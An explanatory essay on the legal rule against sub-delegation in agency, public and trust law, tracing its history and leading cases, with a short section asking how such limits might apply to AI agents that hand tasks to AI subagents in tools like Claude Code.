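# Legal limits on sub-delegation, and whether they could bind AI agents

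## What the rule against sub-delegation says

Sub-delegation means handing on a power or task that one has received from someone else. English law and the legal systems that grew out of it have a rule against this, expressed in the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a person who holds a delegated power cannot delegate it further". For example, a broker asked to sell a house has no right to hand the whole job to a stranger unless the owner has allowed it, openly or by implication. The rule applies to private agents such as brokers, to trustees who manage property for others, and to ministers and public bodies that hold powers under a statute. The exceptions and the consequences of breaking the rule differ between these fields.

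The Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided a case very similar to the broker's in *McCann v Pow* (1975). The estate agents John McCann & Co advertised a property and sent the particulars to a second firm, Douglas and Co, which found the buyer. According to isurv's case summary, *John McCann & Co v Pow*, the buyer told the owner that he had come privately and not from McCann, so the owner assumed he could sell without paying commission. McCann still claimed its commission, arguing that the second firm had acted as its subagent. The court rejected the claim because an estate agent holds a position of discretion and trust, which does not in itself include authority to appoint a subagent.

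### Principals, agents and authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a systematic summary of American case law, defines most of the terms in this field. An agent is a person who has agreed to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty and can change her legal position, for instance by signing a contract that binds her. A subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do the agent's work, and the agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. An agent needs authority to appoint a subagent.

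Authority can be actual or apparent. An agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that a person can act for the principal. Suppose the owner tells buyers that anyone in the broker's office can deal for her, but privately instructs the broker to handle the sale himself. If a colleague of the broker then accepts an offer, the colleague has no actual authority, but the sale may still bind the owner, because her own words led the buyer to think the colleague could accept it. A stranger's assurance that he speaks for the owner would not alone give him apparent authority.

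The rule against sub-delegation applies mainly to discretionary decisions, which call for judgment, such as whether to accept an offer five per cent below the asking price. It applies less to ministerial acts, which only carry out a decision, such as posting the signed acceptance.

### From medieval judges to modern government

The maxim's historical basis is weaker than its reputation suggests. Duff and Whiteside (1929), in *Delegata Potestas Non Potest Delegari*, traced it to medieval commentators on Roman and church law, who wrote that a judge with delegated jurisdiction could not pass it to a third person. Duff and Whiteside found no authority older than Branch's *Maxims* (1753) for applying it more widely.

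English lawyers thought the phrase was their own partly because of a misprint. From 1569 to 1878, the printed editions of Bracton, a thirteenth-century treatise on English law, contained the Latin for "delegated jurisdiction cannot be delegated". The good manuscripts have *nec* ("nor") where the printer set *non* ("not"), and a 1922 edition restored *nec*. In the modern translation in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Property*, the passage means that the king's jurisdiction cannot be delegated "without ordinary jurisdiction remaining with the king himself". The king may therefore delegate his jurisdiction and still keep it. Edward Coke, the leading English legal writer of the early seventeenth century, had presumably read the misprinted text when he used the phrase to argue that the Court of Exchequer must hear certain cases itself rather than send commissioners to hear them.

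Keyes, in *From Delegatus to the Duty to Make Law* (1987), gives Bracton more credit. Keyes says Bracton took a Roman rule about legal representatives and, in other passages, applied it to both the king's judges and attorneys acting for clients. If Keyes is right, the idea was already present in England, though the misprint helps explain how the phrase became famous there.

Joseph Story, a justice of the United States Supreme Court, did most to spread the maxim, in his *Commentaries on the Law of Agency* of 1839. Story wrote that someone who receives authority from another must use it himself, because the principal has placed a personal trust in him. He listed exceptions for cases where the principal permits sub-delegation, either expressly or by implication. Permission may be implied where the law makes sub-delegation indispensable to the task, where it is the custom of the trade, or where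 both sides understood that the work would be done that way. Duff and Whiteside were unimpressed, and read Story as saying only that delegated authority cannot be passed on "unless there is some reason why it should be". American judges nonetheless brought the maxim into constitutional law to argue that a legislature cannot give away its lawmaking power.

### Willis and the missing word

The exceptions are so wide that the maxim may not be a rule at all. John Willis, a law professor at Dalhousie University in Canada, argued in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare* (1943) that it is "at most a rule of construction", meaning a guide to reading the document that grants the power. When a statute gives a discretion to a named authority, the court first reads the statute as if the word "personally" followed the name. It replaces that word with "or any person authorized by it" if the language, scope or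 object of the statute shows that the legislature meant to allow delegation. The court follows the intention of whoever granted the power, and the maxim is only a first guess at that intention.

The wording of the statute seldom settles whether an authority may delegate. According to Willis, the court therefore weighs the legislature's presumed wish for the judgment of the authority it named against its presumed wish for government to keep working in its usual and most effective way. An English court held in 1880 that an inspector of nuisances, whose duties included checking food on sale, did not have to buy a sample in person. Inspectors had too many duties for that, and the statute would have achieved little if they had to buy every sample themselves. In 1936, by contrast, a court held that the General Medical Council could not leave the disciplining of dentists to its executive committee,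 even though the statute gave the council a general power to act through that committee. The disciplinary power mattered too much to the dentist and to the profession. Willis admitted that the result of this weighing is hard to predict, though he thought that courts had mostly sided with the practice of modern government.

His argument is about statutes, and it implies that the Latin maxim binds a broker more tightly than a government department. The presumption is strong, he wrote, when a principal appoints an agent or someone making a will selects a trustee, because one person has chosen another for his qualities. It "wears thin" when a statute names a minister and everyone, including the legislature, knows that some unknown official will do the work.

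Keyes tested Willis's account against Canadian cases from the following decades and found it incomplete. Judges dealing with town by-laws did consider the statute and practical need, but they also asked whether the person who received the power could use it to treat citizens unequally or could leave them unsure what the law required.

### Deciding, getting help and taking advice

The law distinguishes handing on a decision from using help to carry out one's own decisions and from taking advice, though people often confuse the three. Only the first is the kind of sub-delegation that the maxim mainly forbids. A broker hands on a decision if he lets a colleague choose between two offers. He uses help if he asks the colleague to photograph the rooms, and he takes advice if he asks a surveyor what the house is worth and then sets the price himself.

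Someone who is only meant to help with a decision can quickly end up making it. In *Bridge v. R.* (1953), which Keyes discusses, the Supreme Court of Canada considered a by-law that required service stations to close at night unless they had a permit. The city clerk issued a limited number of permits in rotation from a list of names. Most of the judges accepted this as a ministerial task, since the council had already set who would get a permit and when. But the by-law also let the clerk leave out owners who had failed to keep their stations open as authorised, "according to evidence satisfactory to the city clerk". The court struck that part down because judging whether the evidence against an owner is good enough is a decision, and the council had no power to delegate it. One judge would also have struck down the rotation scheme, because he thought the formula was too loose to guarantee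 equal treatment. McCann relied on a similar distinction when it argued that its second firm had only a limited, ministerial role, but the Court of Appeal rejected the argument.

Willis offered a test for whether an authority that acts on advice has delegated its power. It has not if it keeps so much control over each use of the power that one can say it directs "its own mind" to the matter. A general right to supervise, or to take the power back, is not enough. He illustrated the test with two cases about cinema licences. In one, a county council licensed cinemas on condition that they show only films certified by the British Board of Film Censors, a body outside the council. This was delegation, because the board's view settled the matter. In the other, a council reserved the right to waive the condition, so there was no delegation, although the board presumably still did most of the vetting.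 Similarly, a Minister of Justice who signed an order suppressing a newspaper on his subordinates' recommendation, with no knowledge of his own, had still made the decision himself.

The test is easier to meet than it seems. Willis reported an 1897 case in which a local authority validly "approved" a committee's decision by ratifying it afterwards without looking into it. A stricter judge in 1919 thought it was not enough for an inspector to do as he pleased and rely on the authority to approve later. The law was then unsettled on how much attention a person must give a matter before their signature counts as a decision, and the question becomes pressing wherever one person signs off a large volume of others' work.

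### Why the law has the rule

The oldest justification is that the principal chose this person. James Kent, an American judge and treatise writer, wrote in 1827 that a principal hires an agent because he thinks well of the agent's skill and integrity, and that he knows nothing about the substitute. Jeremy Bentham had raised a problem with the rule in 1789, using the example of a traveller who leaves his affairs with a manager and then loses the manager to some accident. If nobody can step in, a rule meant to protect the traveller may ruin him. (Bentham suspected that the maxim owed its success to the similar sound of *delegatus* and *delegare*.) Story's exceptions partly address this problem, because a court can infer permission from the circumstances.

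Choice explains less about public powers, where the people affected did not choose anyone. They need to know who is answerable. In *Miles v. Bough* (1842), another case that Keyes cites, a statute for building a bridge required three trustees, or their clerk, to sign a notice. A clerk working for the trustees' clerk signed instead, and the court held the notice insufficient. Lord Denman said that people who have to pay "have a right to know that the call is made by the proper authority". Willis argued from the rule of law that an official who interferes with a citizen's rights must be able to point to a statute that permits it, and that a statute permitting one official to interfere does not cover another. In private law, the definition of a subagent partly settles who is answerable, since the agent who appointed the subagent remains responsible to the principal.

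Work can also drift from its purpose as it passes from person to person. Kreft's *Non Potest Delegari* (2025) retells *Catlin v. Bell*, an English case of 1815. A woman gave a shipmaster a consignment of hats to sell in the West Indies. He could not find buyers there, so he passed the hats to someone else to sell in Caracas, where an earthquake destroyed them. The shipmaster may well have been trying to help, and he did not cause the earthquake, but he lost the case. The court relied on the special confidence the woman had placed in him, and added that he had no right to give the goods "a new destination". She had agreed to the risks of selling in the West Indies, but sending the hats to Caracas exposed her to different ones. A longer delegation chain, the sequence of people through whom a task passes, creates more opportunities for drift, because each person works from the previous person's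 instructions and may never see what the principal asked for.

### AI agents that call AI subagents

Software now passes tasks along in a similar way. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions for a user. The name comes from engineering, whereas an agent in the Restatement's sense is a person. An AI subagent is an AI agent that receives a task from another AI agent.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows how this works. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a programmer who wants to add a feature to a large body of code and keeps running into side tasks, such as tracing how an existing service handles logins or finding the shared function that formats dates. Each available AI subagent has a short written description. When a task matches one, the main AI agent starts that AI subagent and gives it the job, without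 the user having to ask. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the AI subagent works in its own context window (the text that the model can take into account at one time), with its own instructions and tools, and returns only a summary. The user sees a line in the transcript with the AI subagent's name and a few words about the task.

Some limits already exist. The built-in AI subagent for searching code can read files but cannot write or edit them, while the general-purpose one can also make changes. Both inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them, and a user can turn off delegation. According to claudefa.st, an independent guide that quotes the old wording, Anthropic used to bar AI subagents from starting further AI subagents, but a later release lifted the bar. Anthropic's current documentation refers to nested AI subagents, so a task can now be delegated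 several times in succession.

The owner in the opening example chose her broker. A user of Claude Code chooses the tool, but the main AI agent usually picks the AI subagent and writes its instructions. The subagent may be a second copy of the same model working from a different brief, or it may run on another model. It may have to judge which files matter or what to leave out of the summary, and the user may never learn that there was a choice to make. Which of these tasks may an AI agent delegate, who is responsible for the result, and can law or software enforce the limit?

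## An agent who passes on a sale: De Bussche v Alt

English courts still take their statement of the rule from *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), a Court of Appeal case about a dispute over a steamship. In 1868 Edward de Bussche, a merchant and shipowner from Ryde on the Isle of Wight, wanted to sell two steamers, the *Nymph* and the *Columbine*, in Asia. His lenders in London, John Willis and Son, had a mortgage on the ships and were pressing him for payment. He consigned the ships to Gilman and Co, a firm of merchants in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Yokohama, and told the firm to accept no less than 90,000 dollars for each. According to the law report, the job then passed to someone else.

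Gilman had no office at Nagasaki. In the letter announcing the consignment, Willis and Son assumed that the firm would appoint "some good agent" there, and warned it to choose with great care. William John Alt, a partner in an English trading house with three branches in Japan, heard about the ships and offered to sell them. Gilman authorised him to do so, or to find work for them if nobody bought them. De Bussche knew of the arrangement and corresponded with Alt's manager at Nagasaki about it.

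Alt had a buyer in mind, a Japanese prince who owed him money and wanted a steamer. He wrote to Gilman that cash buyers were hard to find, and proposed buying a ship himself and reselling it on credit. Gilman seemed willing as long as De Bussche got his 90,000 dollars, but the court found no definite arrangement until after 18 March 1869. By then Alt had signed an agreement, dated 24 February, to sell the *Columbine* to the prince for 160,000 dollars, with 75,000 in cash and the rest in two instalments. In a second agreement that day, the prince promised to pay some of his existing debts to Alt early.

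Alt paid Gilman 90,000 dollars for the ship, and Gilman sent the money to De Bussche. The prince eventually paid Alt the full 160,000. De Bussche did not learn until June 1869 that Alt had bought the ship himself, and he sued in 1873. The court ordered Alt to hand over his whole profit, which on the two prices comes to 70,000 dollars. De Bussche had received the minimum he asked for, so he would have struggled to prove a loss, but he did not have to. An agent who secretly profits from the principal's business must give up the profit whether or not the principal is worse off.

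The case also contains a small example of drift. De Bussche had written to Gilman in November 1868 that he would accept 20,000 or 25,000 dollars of the price on credit. Alt said that Gilman never told him this and that his instructions were to take only cash. The evidence was unclear, and the court accepted Alt's account because the point did not affect its decision. If Alt was right, he was looking for a buyer on stricter terms than De Bussche required.

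### Thesiger's rule and its exceptions

Alt's first defence relied on the rule against sub-delegation. He had dealt with Gilman, and if Gilman had no power to make him De Bussche's agent, he owed De Bussche nothing. If this defence had succeeded, the rule, which exists to protect the principal, would have protected Alt, who had profited at De Bussche's expense.

Lord Justice Thesiger, who gave the court's judgment, said that as a general rule an agent cannot make a third person his principal's agent. Nigeria's Supreme Court quoted this statement in a 2001 case that the lawyer Jesse Nwaenyo discusses. Like Kent and Story, Thesiger based the rule on the principal's confidence in a particular person. But business sometimes requires a substitute, and he held that the rule does not apply when the principal has consented. The consent may be express, or a court may infer it from the conduct of the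 principal and agent, the usage of the trade, or the nature of the business, if these show that both of them meant from the start to allow a substitute. Usage matters in a similar way in the law on trustees who employ brokers.

Thesiger also allowed delegation when an unforeseen emergency forces the agent to employ someone else. This exception does not depend on what the parties intended at the start, since neither foresaw the problem. Nwaenyo gives an example from the Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020. An agent in Lagos has to complete a contract in Abia State, a travel ban stops him from going, and he appoints someone who is already there.

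De Bussche's case easily met these tests. He had asked Gilman to sell ships at whatever port they reached, and Gilman could not be at every port. Thesiger thought the job obviously required local substitutes. He also read the letters as express permission to appoint one, and as approval of Alt once Gilman had chosen him.

He then held that when an agent has permission to appoint a substitute and uses it, privity of contract arises between the principal and the substitute, meaning that they are parties to the same contract and each can sue the other on it. This decided the case, because the agent had permission to appoint Alt, and Alt was therefore answerable to De Bussche as if De Bussche had hired him directly.

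According to *Secretarial practice*, an older English manual for company secretaries, the holder of a power of attorney (a document formally appointing one person to act for another) may appoint a substitute only if the document expressly allows it. A clause that allows this does not let the substitute appoint a further one. On that reading, Alt would have needed separate permission to hand the *Columbine* to a broker in Osaka.

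### Subagents and second agents

Section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* gives the modern American rule on subagents. An agent with actual or apparent authority to do so may appoint a subagent, who is then an agent of both the appointing agent and the principal. If this rule had governed the *Columbine* sale, Alt would have owed loyalty to both Gilman and De Bussche, and Gilman would have answered to De Bussche for Alt's conduct. Under other sections, an agent may deal with the principal as the opposite party in the transaction only if the principal consents after the agent discloses every material fact he knows. Alt could therefore have bought the ship if he had told De Bussche about the prince and the 160,000 dollars and De Bussche had consented, but telling Gilman that he was thinking of buying was not enough.

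An agent can also appoint someone who is not a subagent. The Restatement's definition of a subagent covers only "functions that the agent has consented to perform", so if the agent has promised to do a job and gets someone else to do it, that person is a subagent. If the agent's job is to find someone for the principal, the person he finds is the principal's second agent. In an example from the Indian Contract Act of 1872, a landowner tells his solicitor to sell an estate by auction and to employ an auctioneer for the purpose. The auctioneer whom the solicitor picks is the landowner's own agent. The solicitor must choose with ordinary care, but if he does, he is not responsible for the auctioneer's mistakes.

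The classification determines whom the principal can sue, and it is not always obvious in advance. Thesiger called Alt a "substitute" but admitted that the word did not quite fit. Alt was doing part of Gilman's job, as a subagent would, yet the court treated him as if De Bussche had appointed him directly.

### Calico Printers and the missing contract

Later English judges treated the direct contract between De Bussche and Alt as exceptional. The law reporter's 1878 summary had already called the case "one of those special cases" in which privity arises. *Calico Printers v Barclays Bank* shows what ordinarily happens to a principal.

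The Calico Printers' Association shipped goods to Beirut and asked Barclays to collect the price through a foreign bank that the association had nominated. The foreign bank was to release the documents of title only when the buyers paid. The association also asked Barclays to do its best to have the goods stored and insured against fire. Barclays told the foreign bank to warehouse and insure the goods if the buyers refused to pay. Nobody insured them, and a fire destroyed them before the buyers had paid.

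The association sued both banks and lost against both at trial, according to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Calico Printers' Association, Ltd. v. Barclays Bank, Ltd* (1931). Mr Justice Wright found that the foreign bank had been negligent, because it had neither insured the goods nor told Barclays about the situation. But the association had no contract with the foreign bank, so that claim failed. It did have a contract with Barclays, but under that contract Barclays undertook collections "at depositors' risk only" and accepted no liability for storage or insurance, so the claim against Barclays failed too.

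The association's own choice of the foreign bank made no difference. Under Wright's test for a direct contract, as given in the case summary *Calico Printers Association v Barclays Bank Limited*, the principal must have expected a subagent to do part of the work and authorised the agent to create a contract between the principal and the subagent. Wright called the second requirement "a very different matter requiring precise proof". That requirement is hard to reconcile with Thesiger's reasoning, because he had inferred the direct contract from the permission to appoint. Wright's version has prevailed in banking. In *Grosvenor Casinos Ltd v National Bank of Abu Dhabi* (2008), the Commercial Court held that the standard international rules on bank collections do not create a contract between the customer and the collecting bank either.

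A principal can also cite the lack of a contract with a subagent to try to avoid a debt. Two co-owners, Fairlight Art Ventures and the dealer Mark Weiss Ltd, sold a portrait attributed to Frans Hals through Sotheby's in 2011 for $10.75 million. Sotheby's later determined that the picture was counterfeit, repaid the buyer and asked the owners for the money. Only the dealer had signed the agreement with Sotheby's, so Fairlight argued that Sotheby's was the dealer's subagent and had no contract with Fairlight.

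Lady Justice Carr (2020) rejected the argument in the Court of Appeal. She explained that the cases on subagents concern an agent who delegates duties he already owes to his principal. Here the two owners had discussed the offer and both agreed to it, so the dealer signed for both. Lewis Silkin's *Court of Appeal dismisses appeal in painting case* (2020) notes that it did not matter that the agreement left out Fairlight's name. The trial judge had ordered Fairlight to pay Sotheby's 6.55 million dollars, the sale price less the 4.2 million that the dealer had agreed to pay in a settlement. The decision leaves Wright's test in place, but a principal cannot invoke it after personally approving the deal.

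A principal who has no contract with the sub-agent may still have a claim against it in negligence. In *Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1995), the House of Lords allowed investors in the Lloyd's insurance market to sue the agents who managed their underwriting, although some of the investors had contracts only with an intermediary. The association had no such precedent in 1931. The claim is still uncertain today. Lord Goff thought the facts of *Henderson* unusual, and a court may find that people who arranged their contracts in a chain meant each to be liable only to the next.

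### Substitutes in the civil codes

The German, French and Italian civil codes each address the same problem in a few lines. They set out how far the agent remains liable after handing the task on, and two of them give the principal a direct claim against the substitute.

| Provision | Agent had no permission | Agent had permission | Direct claim against the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| German BGB § 664 | The agent has broken the contract and is liable for the resulting loss | The agent is liable only for fault in handing the task over, such as a careless choice of person | § 664 does not provide one |
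| French Code civil art. 1994 | The agent answers for the substitute | If the principal named nobody, the agent answers only if the substitute was notoriously incapable or insolvent | In all cases |
| Italian Codice civile art. 1717 | The agent answers for the substitute, unless the nature of the task made substitution necessary | If the principal named nobody, the agent answers only for fault in the choice, and for the instructions he gave | Yes |

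The German provision presumes, as Thesiger did, that in case of doubt the agent may not transfer the task to a third person. It applies directly only to unpaid mandates. It distinguishes a substitute, who takes over the task, from a helper, who assists while the agent keeps it. The agent answers for a helper's fault as if it were his own. He is therefore more liable for a helper than for a substitute whom the principal has allowed, which makes sense if the principal has agreed to hold the substitute responsible instead.

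That is close to the position of the Indian solicitor who chose an auctioneer. It differs from the Restatement, under which an agent who appoints a subagent stays responsible for the subagent's conduct even if the principal allowed the appointment. French and Italian law reduce the agent's liability once the principal permits a substitute, but they let the principal sue the substitute directly. Under either code, the Calico Printers' Association could have sued the foreign bank without precise proof of a contract, if a court had classed the bank as a substitute. A German principal has to claim in another way, for instance by taking over the agent's claim against the substitute.

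### When the agent had no permission

De Bussche had agreed to a local agent. Suppose instead that a broker hands the sale of a house to a stranger without the owner's permission, and the stranger signs a contract with a buyer. The contract does not normally bind the owner, because the broker had no authority to let the stranger sign for her, so she can refuse to go through with the sale.

She may also like the price, in which case she can ratify the contract, or approve it afterwards as if she had authorised it from the start. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency*, a guide by the law professor Tan Cheng Han, explains the conditions. The stranger must have claimed to act for a principal, and the owner must accept the whole contract. She must decide within a reasonable time, which is shorter for perishable goods such as fruit than for most other things. A buyer who discovers the lack of authority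 can set her a reasonable deadline. If the contract fixes a date, she cannot extend it by ratifying late. For example, someone with a 14-day option to buy land cannot ratify an unauthorised attempt to exercise it on day 20.

Ratification still favours the principal. Under *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), an owner can ratify even after the buyer has withdrawn, which binds the buyer even though nobody had authority to deal with him. Tan reports that critics have severely attacked this rule because, once the buyer has withdrawn, there may be no deal left to approve. The time limits reduce the unfairness because the owner cannot wait to see which way the market moves.

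An owner who ratifies generally gives up her claim against the broker for exceeding his authority. Tan suggests a possible exception for a principal who had little choice, perhaps because refusing the contract would have badly damaged her reputation. A principal who wants to accept the sale but still hold the broker to account for how he made it should therefore be careful about what she approves.

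If she does not ratify, she can refuse to pay commission, as the owner successfully did in *McCann v Pow*. She can also sue the broker for any loss he caused by exceeding his authority, as the owner of the hats sued the shipmaster in *Catlin v Bell*. Refusing commission costs the owner nothing and needs no proof of loss, but it does not help an owner whose goods are already gone.

The disappointed buyer also has a claim. Anyone who deals on behalf of a principal implicitly promises that he has authority to do so, which English and Singaporean lawyers call a warranty of authority. If the promise is false, the buyer can recover his loss from the person who made it, even if that person acted honestly and carefully. This is harsh on a subagent who believed the broker's assurance that the owner had agreed, because he would still have to compensate the buyer and then try to recover the money from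 the broker.

### Bound without having agreed

The owner loses her right to refuse the contract if the stranger had apparent authority. Trade would be slow if every buyer had to check with the principal, so the law lets outsiders rely on appearances that the principal created. Tan gives the example of a principal who ends an agency without telling the people the agent deals with. If the former agent then makes a contract with one of them who doesn't know the agency has ended, the principal is still a party to it. An owner who allowed her broker to use colleagues and later withdrew permission would run the same risk until buyers had reason to know of the change.

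The appearance of authority must come from the principal, so a broker cannot create it by vouching for the stranger. A job title that the principal has given someone may be enough if people in that job usually have the power in question, but the courts look closely at the title. In *Skandinaviska Enskilda v Asia Pacific Breweries* (2011), a company's finance director had arranged loans from several banks. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the title "finance director" did not imply a power to borrow from banks, so the banks could not rely on it to show that he had apparent authority.

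*Kelly v Fraser* (2013) went further in the outsider's favour. The trustees of a company pension plan decided whether to accept transfers from other pension schemes. The head of the company's benefits division ran the plan from day to day and had no power to accept transfers, but he accepted an employee's transfer without telling the trustees. The court held that the trustees were bound by it. They had made him the person who communicated their approvals, so the employee could rely on him when he reported one. Someone in the middle of a delegation chain may therefore be able to commit the principal by announcing that the principal has made a decision, even without the power to make that decision. Tan warns that the distinction between making a decision and communicating it is a fine one, and that courts are reluctant to find this kind of authority.

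Apparent authority protects only the outsider. The owner knew that she had given no permission, so she must ratify the contract before she can enforce it against the buyer. The Restatement allows an agent to appoint a subagent based on apparent authority, but it also requires the agent to stay within his actual authority. If an owner has privately forbidden her broker to use colleagues, he can still appoint one whose signature binds her, but he breaches his duty to her by doing so. She must complete the sale, and she can recover her loss from the broker.

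## Trustees who employ others: Speight v Gaunt and the statutes that followed

A trustee holds property for the benefit of other people, called beneficiaries. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Statutory Powers of Delegation by Trustees* explains that the owner who sets up the trust, the settlor, transfers the property to the trustee on terms that describe how to manage it. For example, a man might leave money in his will to a friend who must invest it, pay the income to his widow and later divide the capital among his children.

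An agent can usually ask the principal whether she accepts a substitute, such as De Bussche. By the time a trustee wants to delegate, the settlor may be dead, and the beneficiaries may be infants. English judges therefore began with a strict rule. In *Turner v Corney* (1841), Lord Langdale said that trustees who take on the management of property for other people have no right to shift that duty to others, and that they remain responsible if they employ an agent.

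Even so, in the eighteenth-century case *Ex parte Belchier*, Lord Hardwicke had allowed trustees to use agents where there was a "moral necessity from the usage of mankind", meaning that careful people doing the same business for themselves would ordinarily use one. It was harder to decide who bore the loss when such an agent stole from the trust.

### Gaunt and the missing £15,275

In February 1881 Isaac Gaunt, a Yorkshire cloth manufacturer, had £15,275 to invest as trustee under the will of John Speight. The beneficiaries were Speight's widow and children in Bradford. The will allowed Gaunt to buy the securities of municipal corporations, and he decided to split the money among securities issued by Leeds, Huddersfield and Halifax.

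He employed a Bradford broker, Richard Ernest Cooke, to buy them. Cooke gave him a bought-note (a broker's confirmation of a purchase) that purported to follow the rules of the London Stock Exchange. Cooke told him the price was due the next day, when the exchange settled its accounts. Gaunt paid him on 24 February. Cooke kept the money without buying the securities, and eventually became insolvent.

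The family sued Gaunt, arguing that some of these securities were not traded on any market and could be obtained only from the corporations themselves, so he should have paid the corporations. They also thought the bought-note should have made him suspicious, because it showed no commission and no date for payment. Gaunt's lawyers replied that the family's own lawyers had drafted and then amended the claim without noticing anything odd about the note. The first judge decided against Gaunt, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. In November 1883 the House of Lords, in *Re Speight. Speight v Gaunt*, held that Gaunt was not liable, though Lord FitzGerald had doubts.

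Gaunt won because he had done what an ordinary prudent man of business would have done. People who bought securities on the London exchange usually paid through their broker, and nothing in the note would have alarmed a person without expert knowledge. But Lord Selborne, the Lord Chancellor, said that Gaunt had to justify the payment, and that a trustee could not hand over trust money "at his own mere will and pleasure". If Cooke had said that the money was a direct loan to the corporations, Gaunt would have had no good reason to pay it to him, and Selborne thought Gaunt would then have been liable.

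The decision left the family with a claim against an insolvent broker. Gaunt had chosen the investments himself, so the decision protected him only for using a broker in the usual way.

### A valuer who gave the answer

Four years later two other Yorkshire trustees lost a case in which they had let an expert do too much. Jonathan Learoyd and William Carter lent £3,000 of trust money as part of a £3,500 loan secured by a mortgage on a brickfield. Their valuers reported that the property was good security for £3,500, but did not say what it was worth or how much of the value lay in the land. When asked what else he had found out about the brickfield, Learoyd said he had told his solicitor to ask whether the borrowers were respectable. When the brickmaking business later ceased, the security lost most of its value.

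In *Learoyd v Whiteley* (1887), the House of Lords said that trustees may rely on a competent valuer for the value of land, but must judge for themselves whether a loan that depends on the success of a brickworks is suitable for a trust. Lord Halsbury called this a duty they could not delegate. Lord Watson added that a valuer's "bare assurance" is not enough without the details that would let the trustees check it.

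The missing details mattered. One of the valuers said in evidence that he had valued the brickworks at £7,200 as a going concern, including only £2,000 for the land, and that it would otherwise have been worth about 10 per cent less, or about £6,480. Courts expected trustees to lend no more than half the value of trade premises, so even on this generous estimate the loan was slightly too large. Although the trustees had acted honestly, they had to make good the loss.

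This test is stricter than some that Willis found in public law, where a minister could adopt a subordinate's recommendation without any knowledge of his own. Learoyd had also considered and adopted a recommendation, but he could not have explained why it was sound.

### Why American law gave up the ban

American law kept a firmer rule for much longer. The 1959 *Restatement* of trust law, an earlier volume in the same series as the *Restatement* on agency, allowed trustees to delegate tasks they could not reasonably be expected to do in person, but not the power to select investments. Breaking the rule could have severe consequences. In 1927 a Washington court said that a trustee who delegates becomes a guarantor, liable for any loss whether or not the delegation caused it.

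Langbein (1994), in *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*, argued for abandoning this rule. He was a law professor at Yale and the reporter, or principal drafter, for the model statute that replaced it, so he was arguing for his own project. He accepted one purpose of the ban. A trustee needs the court's permission to resign, and a trustee who handed over the whole trust would in effect resign and choose a successor without telling anyone. He thought the other purposes did not justify a ban on delegating investment.

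The first of these was the settlor's trust in a particular person, which Story and Thesiger had treated as the basis of the rule for agents. Langbein replied that this rarely applies to investing. A patient may prefer one surgeon, but if that surgeon is unavailable she will accept another rather than go without the operation. A settlor who wants one person to choose the investments can say so in the trust document.

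The second was cost. If a trustee charges for investing and then pays a manager to do it, the trust pays twice. But the trust often paid twice under the ban too. Trustees could take investment advice as long as they made an independent decision about it, so many paid an adviser, routinely approved his recommendations and charged for doing so. When an investment failed, the parties argued about whether the trustee had exercised his own judgment. Langbein thought a court should ask whether the trustee had taken care in choosing, instructing and monitoring the adviser.

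He also doubted that anyone could separate discretionary decisions from ministerial acts well enough to build a rule on the distinction. He quoted William Cary and Craig Bright's remark that "even the most menial of tasks involves some discretion". Under the old rule, a trustee who gave an agent discretion over investments had broken the trust. ERISA, the federal pension statute of 1974, instead allows a pension plan to give investment managers that discretion, and anyone who has it owes the plan duties like a trustee's. The statute covered about $1.5 trillion of pension assets when Langbein wrote.

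A new *Restatement* dropped the ban on delegation in 1992. Under it, a trustee who cannot invest competently may even breach his duty by failing to delegate.

### Choosing, instructing and reviewing

Section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, the model statute that Langbein helped draft, turned the new approach into rules. Most American states have adopted the Act. Greenleaf Trust's *Trustee's Duty to Delegate* (2023) lists only six that use their own standard, including New York and Delaware.

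The text in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Delegation of investment and management functions* (1995) first asks whether a prudent trustee "of comparable skills" could properly delegate the function in the circumstances. If so, the trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution at three stages:

1. The trustee selects the agent. Kansas adds a list of things to look into, and the Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2019) includes the manager's experience, past performance, insurance and professional licences.
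2. The trustee sets the scope and terms of the delegation, which must fit the purposes of the trust. According to the official comment to section 9, no prudent trustee could agree to a clause that leaves the trust without a remedy for reckless mismanagement. A trustee whose own fee already covers investing should normally reduce it.
3. The trustee periodically reviews what the agent has done, to check both performance and compliance with the terms.

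A trustee who does all this is not liable for the agent's decisions. If Gaunt's case arose under section 9, a court would ask how he picked Cooke and what he told Cooke to do, as well as whether other people paid their brokers the same way.

The agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care to comply with the terms of the delegation. This makes the second stage more important than it looks, because a manager told only to "invest sensibly" has very few terms to comply with.

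Section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code, a later model statute on trusts in general, repeats the three stages. It differs mainly in scope. Section 9 covers investment and management, while section 807 covers a trustee's "duties and powers" of every kind, as the West Virginia Legislature's *Delegation by trustee* shows. The Illinois Statutes' *Delegation by trustee* still begins with the old rule, a duty not to delegate acts that involve judgment and discretion, but makes prudent delegation an exception.

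### The English Trustee Act

England made a similar change with the *Trustee Act 2000*, which carried out recommendations from the Law Commission's *Trustees’ Powers and Duties* project. The Act gives trustees a general power to employ agents unless the trust document restricts it, but it is more specific than section 9 about which functions they may not delegate.

Under section 11, the trustees of a private trust can delegate anything except four kinds of function:

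- deciding whether or how to distribute the trust's assets
- deciding whether a fee or other payment comes out of income or capital
- appointing a trustee
- using a power to delegate, or to appoint someone to hold the assets, that the trust document or another statute gives them

Trustees can therefore let an agent sell a house and invest the proceeds, but they must decide themselves which grandchild receives the money. They must also perform the second function on the list themselves, because one beneficiary often receives the income and another the capital, so charging a fee to either fund takes money from a particular person.

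For charities, the Act instead lists what trustees may delegate. They can employ agents to carry out decisions the trustees have already made, to invest, and to raise funds in most ways. The *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* explain that the Act distinguishes between producing income for the charity's purposes and carrying out those purposes. For example, a famine relief charity can hire a fund manager, but its trustees must decide which famine to relieve.

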